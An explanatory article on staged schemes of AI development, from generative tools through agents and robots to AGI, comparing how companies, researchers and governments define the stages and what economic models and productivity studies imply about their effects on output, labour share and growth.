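# Stages of AI progress, from generative tools to agents, robots and AGI, and their effects on the economy

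## What staged views of AI claim, and the economics needed to test them

Staged views of artificial intelligence (AI) divide its development into successive stages, each with a predicted effect on the economy. Companies, researchers and governments publish versions that differ in the names and number of stages. Four stages recur: generative tools, agents, robots and artificial general intelligence (AGI).

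A generative tool produces text, images or code on request, while a person directs each use. For example, someone asks OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, for a draft letter, then corrects it and sends it. The economic claim at this stage is the fairly modest one that some tasks become cheaper. The economist Anton Korinek points out in his lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI* that such a tool makes workers more productive, and so makes their labour more valuable.

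An agent pursues a goal over many steps, using software and other tools, with little direction. When given a report of a fault in a computer program, for example, Anthropic's Claude Code searches the program for the cause, edits the files, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. This stage brings a different kind of economic claim, that a firm running agents has in effect taken on extra workers. Growth models that follow this idea count agents as labour. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls them "virtual remote workers" and sketches an optimistic scenario with billions of them, each running a hundred times faster than a person.

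The robot stage introduces physical AI, which perceives and acts in the physical world through machines or vehicles. Waymo's driverless taxis are a working example. In staged views of AI, automation now extends to driving, building, cleaning and nursing, which software alone can't do.

AGI is AI able to do the work people do across nearly all fields. No system is undisputedly AGI. The nearest candidate is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", but when reporters asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chip company NVIDIA, went further and said that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026)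 points out that neither man gave a definition or a test.

The largest economic claim concerns the last stage, AGI. Restrepo (2025) argues that if computing power can perform all economically valuable work, output grows as fast as computing power does and is no longer limited by the number of people. But this claim depends on how AGI is defined. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, define it as performing all *cognitive* tasks at least as well as a skilled human. A system could meet that standard without robots, in which case AGI, the fourth stage, would come before robots, the third.

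### Capability, use and economic structure

A stage scheme usually combines three claims. The first is about capability, or what an AI system can do. The second is about use, or how many firms and households use the system and for how much of their work. The third is about economic structure, which covers who or what does the work, how firms organise it, and who receives the income.

Driverless taxis illustrate the difference between capability, use and structure. A car's ability to cross a city without a driver is a fact about capability, while the share of all taxi rides that such cars provide is a measure of use. Structural questions include whether driving disappears as an occupation and whether the money that drivers earned goes to the owners of the cars. The capability could be established while driverless cars provided almost no taxi rides and the structure had not begun to change.

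In their research agenda *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal note that "AGI" refers to a kind of technology, while "transformative AI" refers to an outcome, a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. They therefore separate test scores for AI and robots from measures of productivity, industry structure and the division of income.

A technology can work long before it changes the economy. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* observes that earlier technologies showed up in economic data years or decades later, after firms had changed how they worked. The standard example is the electrification of factories. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) quotes a description of that change as "a long-delayed and far from automatic business".

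People who agree about what AI will be able to do can therefore disagree about its effects on the economy, and apparently they do. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked experts for forecasts and analyzed why they differed. Most of the disagreement was about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, rather than how fast AI would progress. An argument that infers economic effects directly from AI's capabilities leaves out the question on which the experts are most divided.

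### Tasks, labour share and productivity

Economic models of automation use the task as the unit of work and treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A radiologist reads scans but also does many other things, so software that reads scans takes over only part of the job.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models an economy in which either people or machines can perform each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Automation is the switch from people to machines. The task stays the same while the method changes. Farmers, for example, have always tilled soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. If machines improve smoothly, a firm switches when the machine and the worker cost the same, so the switch itself brings no gain. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have.

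Two measures describe how such switching affects a whole economy. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital (machines, buildings, software). According to Jones and Tonetti, it averaged 65% in American private business between 1950 and 2023, which leaves 35% for capital.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Its growth is the part of output growth that extra inputs do not explain. Economists calculate it by weighting the growth of each input by its share of income and subtracting the total from output growth. If output rises by 3% in a year, capital by 3% and hours of work by 1%, then with the American income shares of 0.35 for capital and 0.65 for labour, the inputs account for 0.35 × 3 + 0.65 × 1 = 1.7 percentage points, and TFP growth is the remaining 1.3. The distinction matters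 for AI because a country that builds many data centres will produce more simply by having more capital. TFP growth shows whether it has also become better at turning inputs into output.

### How easily one thing replaces another

Most of the argument about AI and growth depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which buyers increase the quantity of one good relative to another when its relative price falls by 1%. Economists call two goods substitutes if the elasticity is above one and complements if it is below one. Trammell and Korinek's extreme example of complements is left and right shoes, which have an elasticity of zero because nobody wants more left shoes than right shoes, however cheap left shoes become. Factory-made and handmade goods are substitutes, and when factory goods became plentiful, people spent more of their income on them.

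With complements, by contrast, total spending on a good falls when its price falls. If the elasticity is one half, a 10% fall in price raises quantity by only about 5%. Computers seem to fit this pattern. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet Jones and Tonetti find that computers' share of American business income has fallen since 2000, from 4.3% to 3.0%.

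A machine and a worker may be perfect substitutes within a task, since either can do it, while the tasks are complements, since a product needs all of them. For example, software that writes a building's specifications replaces the person who wrote them, but the building still needs a bricklayer.

### What happens when some tasks become free

The usual way to combine many tasks into one figure for output is the constant-elasticity formula:

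Y = [ Σ αᵢ · Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the amount of task i done, αᵢ is the weight of that task, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is below one, every task is essential. Even if the amounts of all the other tasks became infinite, the amount of the remaining task would still limit output. Such a task is a bottleneck, or in Jones's term a weak link.

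With σ at one half, both exponents become −1 and the formula reduces to something much friendlier:

1/Y = α₁/Y₁ + α₂/Y₂ + α₃/Y₃ + …

The same arithmetic gives the average speed of a journey with several legs. If αᵢ is each leg's share of the distance and Yᵢ is the speed on that leg, then Y is the average speed for the whole trip. A task's share of GDP (gross domestic product, the value of everything a country produces in a year) corresponds to a leg's share of the *travel time*. If one leg becomes instantaneous, the traveller saves only the time that leg used to take. If that was a share s of the total, the trip now takes 1−s times as long, and average speed rises to 1/(1−s) times its old level.

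The same holds for output. If tasks that make up a share s of GDP become free and unlimited, output rises to 1/(1−s) times what it was. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would make the country about 2% richer. Output would double if the share were half of GDP, and rise twentyfold if it were 95%.

The share s measures what tasks cost today, not how many there are or how impressive they look, so a thousand tasks that already cost almost nothing make up a very small share. The gains are concentrated at high values of s. Each halving of the part of the economy that remains scarce doubles output, so raising s from 95% to 97.5% adds more output than raising it from zero to 95%.

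One half is a convenient value for σ, and perhaps a generous one. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their baseline. They cite recent estimates of between 0.4 and 0.7 for the ease with which capital replaces labour, and treat such figures as an upper limit for substitution between tasks. The general formula for the gain is (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)), which gives these multiples of the old level of output:

| Share of GDP that becomes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
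|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

At σ = 1 the gain is infinite for any share. The row for one third is Jones and Tonetti's rough case for automating all cognitive work, because about two thirds of GDP goes to labour and they assume that half of this pays for cognitive work.

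The table also shows why published figures that seem to conflict may be consistent. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a calculation by Jones in which half of all economic inputs are taken over by AI and GDP rises by only 19%. The simple formula gives a rise of 100%. The difference is due entirely to the elasticity, which Jones sets at about 0.2.

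### What the example leaves out

The calculation assumes that nothing else changes, so people who did the newly free tasks don't move to other work. In practice, many would. Suppose labour initially does all the work, every worker is equally good at every task, and displaced workers spread themselves over the remaining tasks. More of each scarce task then gets done, and with σ at one half the gain is squared. Freeing half the economy multiplies output by four instead of two, and freeing 95% multiplies it by four hundred. Real workers fall somewhere between moving freely and not moving at all. Jones and Tonetti expect that people will still be rewiring renovated buildings and running kindergarten classes for decades, but a redundant programmer can't take up either job immediately.

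"Free and unlimited" is an exaggeration in the other direction, though how much it matters depends on s. If half the economy became ten times as productive, with σ at one half and no one changing jobs, output would grow to 1.8 times its original level, close to the full doubling. If 95% of the economy did, output would grow to about 7 times its original level, far short of twenty.

The formula also compares two levels of output without giving the years between them. A doubling over twenty years would add about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth, a large increase given that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year on average for 150 years. Infinite software arriving over a decade would add 0.2 points a year for those ten years and nothing afterwards. Conversable Economist notes that organisational and political change can be one of the slow links, so the date at which a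 machine becomes able to do a task may be a poor guide to when output responds.

The example also leaves out new products, faster research and investment in more machines. Omitting investment matters most for the later stages. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, objects that the elasticity stops mattering once the remaining weak links no longer depend on human labour. The objection is sound as far as it goes. A scarce task holds output back only while nobody can get more of it done, and human tasks are scarce because investment can't produce more humans.

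Economists call an input reproducible if investment can raise its quantity, as it can for machines but not for land. Korinek (2024) uses this distinction to describe economic history. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was the bottleneck because population grew until the land could feed no more people. Afterwards, machines multiplied faster than people, so labour became the scarce input and wages rose. Agents and robots would make labour reproducible, since a firm could add workers by building another server farm or robot. The share s could then in principle reach one, at which point 1/(1−s) has no finite value and human labour no longer limits output. The scarce inputs would be those that investment still could not reproduce, which Korinek lists as land, raw materials and perhaps energy.

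## The main stage schemes and how they define each stage

Seven schemes published between 2018 and 2025 divide the development of AI into stages. Some define the stages by the kind of system, some by how capable the system is, and some by how far people have put it to use.

### Schemes that sort by kind of system

The oldest of the seven schemes is by Kai-Fu Lee, a former president of Google China who runs a venture capital firm. *The Four Waves of A.I.* (Lee, 2018) sorts applications mainly by the data they learn from. "Internet AI" learns from what people click on and buy, and chooses what to show them next. "Business AI" learns from records that companies already hold, such as a bank's past loans, and predicts which borrowers will default. "Perception AI" collects new data through cameras, microphones and other sensors. "Autonomous AI" combines the other three in machines that move and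 handle objects, such as driverless cars and fruit-picking robots.

Lee sets no test for entering a wave. He describes the four waves as happening at the same time, with different starting points and speeds. In a talk covered in IEEE ComSoc's *SVIEF Kai-Fu Lee Keynote*, he said business AI began in 2004, perception AI in 2011 and autonomous AI in 2015.

Lee cites an estimate by the accounting firm PwC that AI will add about $16 trillion to world GDP by 2030, which he doesn't divide among the waves. He also predicts that many routine jobs will disappear, because AI does single tasks with superhuman accuracy and most jobs consist of a single task. This prediction depends mostly on the second premise, which conflicts with economic models that treat a job as a bundle of tasks. His boldest claim, made in BCG's interview *How AI Will Reshape Companies, Industries, and Nations*, is that the fourth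 wave, autonomous AI, would require companies "to completely rebuild themselves". In the car industry, for example, he expected people to stop buying cars and order rides instead.

The scheme has no wave for systems that write text or code, or for AGI, which Lee thought was dozens of breakthroughs away.

Jensen Huang's sequence does include generative AI, and it has changed almost every time he has presented it. At the CES trade show in January 2025, he went from perception AI to generative AI to physical AI, according to NVIDIA. Two months later, at NVIDIA's own conference, he added agentic AI between generative and physical AI. He briefly defines each stage in Rev's transcript, *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*. Perception AI recognises images and speech. Generative AI turns one kind of content into another, such as text into pictures. Agentic AI reasons, plans and uses tools.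 Physical AI understands things like friction and inertia, as a robot must.

In his March 2026 keynote, reproduced in NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026), Huang described AI that first perceives, then generates, then reasons and finally does "productive work". He tied the last three steps to ChatGPT, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and Claude Code, respectively. He mentioned robots elsewhere in the speech but no longer included them in the sequence. He did not give a score or threshold for entering a stage in any of these versions.

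His economic claims are largely about demand for computing. In 2025 he said that each wave "opens up new market opportunities for all of us", and that agents and reasoning needed easily 100 times more computation than the industry had expected a year earlier. In 2026 he estimated that the computation required for the work had risen 10,000-fold in two years and usage perhaps 100-fold, which he multiplied to get a millionfold rise in demand. He expected at least $1 trillion of business for NVIDIA's systems through 2027. He also predicted that the $2 trillion software industry would grow to several trillion by renting out specialised agents as workers, as well as selling tools.

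*AI generations* (2025), a review from the University of Florida, divides AI into four overlapping generations. AI 1.0 recognises patterns and processes information, AI 2.0 makes decisions in digital environments, and AI 3.0 acts in the physical world. AI 4.0, which the review calls speculative, would set its own goals and might have some form of consciousness.

The review's main contribution is to explain why the field moved from one stage to the next. Until about 2012, a shortage of good algorithms held it back. Theshortage was then of computing power, which became affordable partly because the video game market had driven down the price of graphics chips. Since about 2024 the shortage has been of specialised data, so developers of robots and driverless cars build simulated worlds to train them in. The review treats economics more as a cause of AI progress than as an effect.

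The boundaries between the generations are loose. The review's examples of AI 2.0 failures include a biased credit-scoring system and a program that misdiagnosed skin cancer. Both systems only classify or predict, which is AI 1.0 by the review's own definition.

### Schemes that sort by ability

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) has much more exact definitions. It rates a system on separate scales for performance, generality and autonomy.

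The performance scale compares a system with people. An "Emerging" system (level 1) equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. Among adults who have the relevant skill, a "Competent" system (level 2) would rank in at least the 50th percentile, an "Expert" system (level 3) in at least the 90th, and an "Exceptional" system (level 4) in at least the 99th. A "Superhuman" system (level 5) outperforms everyone.

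The generality scale has two values, narrow and general. A general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a level 5 narrow system, while the 2023 version of ChatGPT was a level 1 general system. Robotic ability adds to generality, but AGI doesn't require it.

Autonomy describes the working relationship between a person and an AI. The AI can be a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert that leads while people assist, or a fully autonomous agent. Better performance makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but designers may still choose a lower one.

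Morris and colleagues deliberately leave deployment out of their definition of AGI. A system able to replace workers would count as AGI even if the law kept it out of every workplace. Their economic claims are loose and include no figures. They say Competent AGI "may precipitate rapid societal change", and that Expert AGI would probably displace jobs as machines became able to replace workers in one industry after another.

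They also propose no test. To count as Competent AGI, a system must match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, but they don't specify which tasks count or what proportion it must pass. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, rates the scheme highly for making generality explicit and for its clear position on autonomy. The audit also finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail, and that the choice of benchmarks and any future revision remain tied to DeepMind. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) use five grades of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. A later review, *Defining AI Agents* (2026), reports their objection that DeepMind's scale treats generality as all or nothing.

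DeepMind has since revised the scheme. In September 2025 a new version of the paper renamed level 4, originally "Virtuoso", as "Exceptional". A larger change came in March 2026, when Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, wrote that there was still "no clear framework for measuring progress" towards AGI. Three of them had also worked on the levels. Their proposal is a profile across ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. People and AI systems would do the same unpublished tasks, and the profile would show what percentage of the people the system beat on each faculty. (A separate DeepMind scheme from 2026 runs from minimal AGI to superintelligence.)

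The comparison group has also changed. The levels used adults skilled at the task, but the group is now a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A system could beat the median of the new group on all ten faculties and still draft contracts worse than the median lawyer. Burnell and colleagues recommend separate tests on real workflows to predict economic impact.

OpenAI's scale is less precise. Executives presented it to staff in July 2024, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by TechCentral, and planned to share it with investors. It has five levels:

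1. Chatbots, which converse in ordinary language.
2. Reasoners, which solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools to hand.
3. Agents, which can spend several days taking actions for a user.
4. Innovators, which help to invent things.
5. Organisations, which can do the work of an entire organisation.

OpenAI put itself at level 1, close to level 2, and described the scale as a work in progress. In December 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, indicated that a reasoning model had reached level 2, as Windows Central reported.

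The top level makes an implicit economic claim by describing a firm that needs no workers. OpenAI's charter is more explicit, defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. But Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, points out that AGI is not among the five levels, so they don't show how close the company thinks it is to AGI.

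OpenAI's more recent plans use dates and company phases. According to The Decoder, one goal was an AI system with the abilities of a "research intern" by September 2026. In *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026), Altman and Pachocki divide OpenAI's history into a research phase, a product phase and a third phase now starting, in which the economy "is beginning to reshape around AI". They give no measurements to support this claim about the economy, and they don't mention the five levels. Their statement that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want" is hard to reconcile with the top level, at which AI does all the work of an organisation.

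### Schemes that sort by use

Microsoft's 2025 Work Trend Index report, *The Year the Frontier Firm Is Born*, describes three phases of AI use in firms. In the first, every employee has an AI assistant. In the second, agents join teams as "digital colleagues" and take on particular tasks under human direction. In the third, people set the direction for agents that run whole business processes, and check in as needed. In a supply chain, for instance, agents would handle the logistics while staff dealt with exceptions and managed supplier relationships.

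A firm's phase therefore depends on how it divides the work. Microsoft claims that firms organised this way can buy intelligence on demand and grow faster, and it expected every organisation to be moving towards this model within two to five years. The report draws on a survey of 31,000 workers in 31 countries. The survey is decent evidence of what people report and intend, but it can't show that firms in the third phase produce more.

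China's "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council issued in August 2025, sets stages for the whole country. By 2027, the plan aims for AI to be deeply integrated into six areas, including science, industry, consumption and public services, and for new smart devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption. By 2030, it aims for adoption above 90% and for the "intelligent economy" to be an important source of growth. By 2035, it aims for China to have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society".

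This is the only one of the seven schemes with numerical targets for use. The plan doesn't specify whether the percentages refer to people, firms or devices. If they refer to firms, a factory with one agent answering emails might count the same as one run largely by agents.

### What separates one stage from the next

| Scheme | Kind of output | Autonomy | Physical reach | Breadth | Share of the economy |
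|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee's four waves | Partly | Last wave | Last two waves | No | No |
| Huang's 2025 sequence | Yes | From agentic AI on | Last stage | No | No |
| AI 1.0 to 4.0 | Yes | From 2.0 on | 3.0 | No | No |
| DeepMind's levels | No | Separate scale | Optional | Narrow or general | No |
| OpenAI's levels | Yes | From level 3 on | No | Level 5 | No |
| Microsoft's phases | No | Yes | No | From tasks to whole processes | No |
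| China's AI Plus | No | No | No | No | Yes, as a rate of use |

Autonomy is the most common criterion for separating stages, though the schemes define it somewhat differently. The table omits two other important criteria. Lee separates stages mainly by the source of the data, and DeepMind mainly by skill relative to people.

The last column is nearly empty, which makes it hard to derive an economic forecast from a stage. None of the seven schemes specifies the share of GDP that AI would take over or the elasticity of substitution between tasks. DeepMind's "most cognitive tasks", for example, counts tasks without weighting them by cost.

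OpenAI's charter comes closer, because it refers to economic value. If "most economically valuable work" means just over half of all work, measured by what it earns, then AGI would cover about a third of the economy, given the American labour share. Making all of that work free would raise output by roughly a fifth to a half, depending on the elasticity, though investment and job changes could add a great deal more. Still, a system could meet OpenAI's definition of AGI without bringing the explosive growth people associate with the term. A scheme could also start from production, as the research organisation Forethought does with its phases of industrial growth.

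### Where a robotaxi belongs

The schemes place Waymo's driverless taxis at different stages. Lee puts them in his final wave. They also fall in the last stage of Huang's 2025 sequence, physical AI, but have no obvious place in his 2026 sequence except as AI that does work. In the "AI 1.0 to 4.0" scheme, they belong to the third of four stages, followed only by speculative conscious machines.

On DeepMind's scale, a self-driving car is a narrow system, however well it drives. Morris and colleagues expect that a car able to drive itself under all conditions would be a level 4 or 5 narrow AI. Waymo's cars work only in certain areas, so the car industry's scale puts them one level below cars that can drive themselves under all conditions.

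OpenAI's levels hardly apply to a Waymo car. It can't solve problems at the level of a doctorate, and it acts for its passenger for minutes rather than days, yet it does a paid job from start to finish with nobody at the wheel. Microsoft's scheme applies to companies, so it can't place the car itself, but Waymo looks like a firm in the third phase because software does the driving and people supervise.

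The schemes classify Claude Code in nearly the opposite way. It is Huang's own example of the final step in 2026 and sits around OpenAI's level 3, but it fits none of Lee's waves well. Someone who says AI has "reached the last stage" could therefore mean a taxi or a programming assistant, which affect different workers and need different investment.

### Objections to the schemes

Many of the thresholds are vague. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* suggested that the companies might only be replacing one vague term with another, since "human-level problem solving" may be as hard to define as AGI. This criticism is fair to OpenAI and Huang, but less fair to DeepMind, whose percentiles can at least be measured once someone has chosen the tasks.

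OpenAI's top levels also go beyond human ability, although the company presented the scale as a way to track progress towards human-level AI. A level 5 system would do the work of a large company, which takes thousands of people, and would probably do it faster. That is closer to superintelligence than to human-level AI. A level 4 system might also exceed human ability if it invented things that people had tried and failed to invent.

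Some organisations, such as many grocery shops and taxi firms, run well without anyone who has a doctorate, so an AI system might manage one of them before it met the test for level 2. In that case, the five levels look like separate achievements that a company could reach in a different order.

Another objection is that the scales mix what AI can do with how people use it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision. With the same capabilities, a developer can build an agent that needs a person at every step or one that a person only observes. The paper's five levels are named after the user's role, from operator to observer. A firm that stops asking staff to approve each of a coding agent's edits has moved up Microsoft's phases, even though the software is the same. A firm can also get a better model and stay in the same phase because it still uses the model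 as a typing aid.

DeepMind's separate scales avoid most of this confusion, but Morris and colleagues concede that a system can perform worse in use than in a test. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert, but thought it might be only Competent in practice because most people struggled to write good instructions for it.

Some definitions go further and define the stage by its economic results. METR's *AGI*, an overview by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists definitions that require $100 billion in profits or world GDP growth of 10%. These criteria are at least measurable. But if AGI means AI that makes the world economy grow by 10% a year, the claim that AGI will bring 10% growth is true by definition, so it isn't a forecast.

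Finally, several of the schemes come from companies or people with a commercial interest in the stages they describe. NVIDIA makes the chips for agents and robots. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (Liang, 2025), which comes from the chipmaker MediaTek, describes three phases: more computing to train models, then more computing for each answer, then agents and robots. Microsoft sells assistants and agents to the firms it ranks, and Lee invests in technology companies. OpenAI had a more unusual interest in 2024. Goldman notes that OpenAI's board was responsible for deciding when the company had attained AGI, and that its commercial terms with Microsoft covered only pre-AGI technology.

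This is a reason to separate the schemes' descriptions from their forecasts, though it doesn't make the schemes false, and a chipmaker may well see demand before anyone else does. Huang's account of what Claude Code does is easy to check. His figure for orders is good evidence that customers expect agents to pay off, but it measures spending on AI, while the economic claim is about what that spending will produce.

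### The case for a rough scale

Defenders of the schemes can accept much of this and still find them useful. Morris and colleagues point to the standard levels of driving automation, which gave engineers and regulators a common language for discussing policy and progress. They hope that levels of AGI will do the same for comparing models, assessing risks and writing rules. The blog post *Levels of Autonomy* makes a similar case and applies one scale to driving, writing and programming. The scale runs from no assistance, through stages where a person is fully in charge or has the final say, to no human involvement. The post calls such hierarchies "hugely helpful" for specifying what one supports or opposes.

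The argument is strongest for scales like that one, which have a single dividing line and settle a practical question. If a hospital knows that its software drafts letters but a doctor must approve each one, it can budget for the doctor's time and decide who is liable for mistakes. The driving levels also have the advantage of covering only one activity, whereas a scale for all of AI has to average over thousands, and a system can be very good at some and very poor at others.

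Planning often needs less precision than forecasting, though, and even a crude division between software that acts on a computer and machines that act in the street is enough for planners to know where to start. A city expecting robotaxis has to sort out traffic rules, insurance and kerb space, while a ministry expecting office agents has to think about data access and who approves decisions.

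## Generative tools: from time saved on tasks to national output

A generative tool makes some tasks cheaper, and how much richer that makes a country depends on how much the country spends on those tasks. Suppose a country spends $4 of every $100 on bookkeeping, and a new tool cuts that cost by a quarter, to $3. The country can now produce everything it did before with 1% fewer inputs, or produce about 1% more with the same inputs, so total factor productivity (TFP) rises by about 1%.

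Economists call the general rule Hulten's theorem. For small improvements,

TFP gain ≈ share of GDP that goes to the affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

Hulten's rule leaves out the elasticity of substitution, which made so much difference when tasks became free. When a task becomes only slightly cheaper, its share of total spending barely changes, whatever the elasticity. In the bookkeeping example, the constant-elasticity formula with σ at one half gives a rise of 1.01%, almost the same as the rule gives. The difference is much greater for large savings. In the earlier example, where half the economy became ten times as productive, the full formula gave a gain of about 80%. Hulten's rule gives only 45%, which is half of the 90% fall in costs. The rule is therefore better suited to a tool that saves a little time on office work than to AGI.

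The rule also assumes that prices reflect costs and that people put the time they save to equally valuable use. If an accountant finishes early and has nothing else to do, the time saved adds nothing to GDP.

### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu used this rule to estimate how much AI would add to American productivity over ten years, in a paper published as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025).

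He began with the share of the economy that AI could affect. Eloundou and colleagues had estimated in 2023 that tasks worth 19.9% of GDP were "exposed", meaning that a language model could significantly cut the time they take. But a firm won't automate a task if the system costs more than it saves. The only good evidence on this came from Svanberg and colleagues, who studied computer vision, software that interprets images. At the prices of the time, using it would have saved American firms money on only 23% of the tasks it could do. Multiplying the two figures gives 4.6% of GDP.

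For the saving on each task, Acemoglu took the average of two trials, one of writing and one of customer support, which comes to 27% of labour costs. Labour is only part of what a task costs, so he multiplied again by labour's share of the cost, 0.57 in the 2024 version. The whole calculation is then

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.7%

That is the total gain over the ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. In the published version, the labour share is slightly lower and the result is 0.66%.

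Acemoglu thought even this estimate was probably too high. The trials covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn, with a clear measure of success. Many of the tasks still to come are harder, such as working out why a patient keeps coughing, where the right answer depends on context and may never be confirmed. He allowed for smaller savings on those tasks and put the gain below 0.53%.

### The same formula with other inputs

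In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) kept Acemoglu's formula and his labour share of 0.57 but read the evidence on the other three inputs differently.

| Input | Acemoglu, 2024 version | Aghion and Bunel, low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP exposed | 19.9% | 18.5% | 60% | 68% |
| Share of that worth automating | 23% | 23% | 50% | 80% |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 27% | 40% | 40% |
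| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| Gain per year, in percentage points | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 1.24 |

The central estimate is nearly ten times Acemoglu's because all three inputs are higher and they are multiplied together. Exposure is 3 times as high, the profitable share 2.2 times and the saving 1.5 times.

Aghion and Bunel's strongest argument is that the 23% figure is based on a fixed price of AI for a decade, when computing had been getting about 22% cheaper each year. They calculate that at that rate, about half of the exposed tasks would be worth automating within ten years. If costs halved every year, the share would reach about 80%. They also point out that computer vision is a narrow field and that other kinds of AI had improved faster.

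The exposure figure of 60% is harder to defend. It comes from work by Pizzinelli and colleagues that looks at the abilities a job requires instead of its tasks, and it counts tasks without weighting them by their value. Aghion and Bunel assume that the exposed share of GDP is similar. A broader definition of exposure also includes work that AI helps with only a little, so the average saving should be lower than in trials of tasks that suit AI well. The central estimate combines the broad definition with the high saving, so it is probably too large for the tools of 2024.

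Estimates by economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fall in between. *Miracle or Myth?* adds likely adoption rates and trade between industries to the same kind of calculation, and puts the gain at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of TFP growth a year. A later synthesis, *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025), gives 0.3 to 0.7 points for the United States and up to 50% less for other G7 members.

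Some economists estimate AI's effect without counting tasks. Aghion and Bunel estimate that productivity would grow by an extra 1.3 percentage points a year if AI repeated the effect of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, and by an extra 0.8 points if it repeated that of the American computer boom of the late 1990s. Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London starts from firms' investment in software, research and data. In the abstract of a lecture hosted by MS2Discovery, he puts the gain in output per worker at up to 1 point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe. These methods allow for effects that a list of tasks would miss, but they depend on the assumption that AI resembles earlier technologies.

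### The early trials

The savings in these calculations come from experiments with tools that are now several generations old.

The largest of these studies, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), covered 5,172 customer-support workers at a large company that sells business software. The company gave them an assistant built on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. The assistant followed each customer chat and suggested replies, which workers could use, edit or ignore. Because the company introduced it gradually, the researchers could compare workers who had it with those who did not have it yet.

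With the assistant, people resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The less skilled and less experienced gained most, about 30%, and workers with two months in the job did as well as unassisted colleagues with more than six. The best workers became only slightly faster, and the quality of their conversations fell a little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant had learned the best workers' habits and spread them to others. Workers who had used the software kept some of their added speed when it failed. A field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, suggests a similar pattern across skill levels. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports signs that AI can disrupt the way top performers work.

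*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reports the writing trial. About 450 graduates in professional jobs did short writing tasks typical of their occupations, such as press releases and reports, and a random half were allowed to use ChatGPT. That half took 40% less time, and graders rated their work higher without knowing who had used ChatGPT. Here too, the weaker writers gained most.

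In a third early trial, by Peng and colleagues, programmers wrote a simple web server. Those with GitHub's coding assistant took less than half as long as those without it. Aghion and Bunel included this result, which is the main reason their estimated saving is 40%. Acemoglu left it out because the task was so narrow. Writing a simple web server is also a standard exercise, so the assistant's training data probably included many examples.

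All three trials gave people a task that the tool could do well, and in the writing and programming trials the task was self-contained. Ordinary work often involves a large existing project and knowledge that nobody has written down.

### METR's trials with experienced programmers

METR, which evaluates AI systems, tested AI in that kind of work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 programmers who maintained large public software projects and had worked on them for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks they needed to do, typically fixing a bug or adding a feature, and the researchers decided at random whether to allow AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant, with the Claude models of early 2025.

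Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected to be 24% faster, and afterwards still believed they had been 20% faster. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted that tasks would take almost 40% less time. The researchers examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including the programmers' deep knowledge of their own code, which left less for the AI to add. They cautioned that the result did not carry over to other programmers or to later models.

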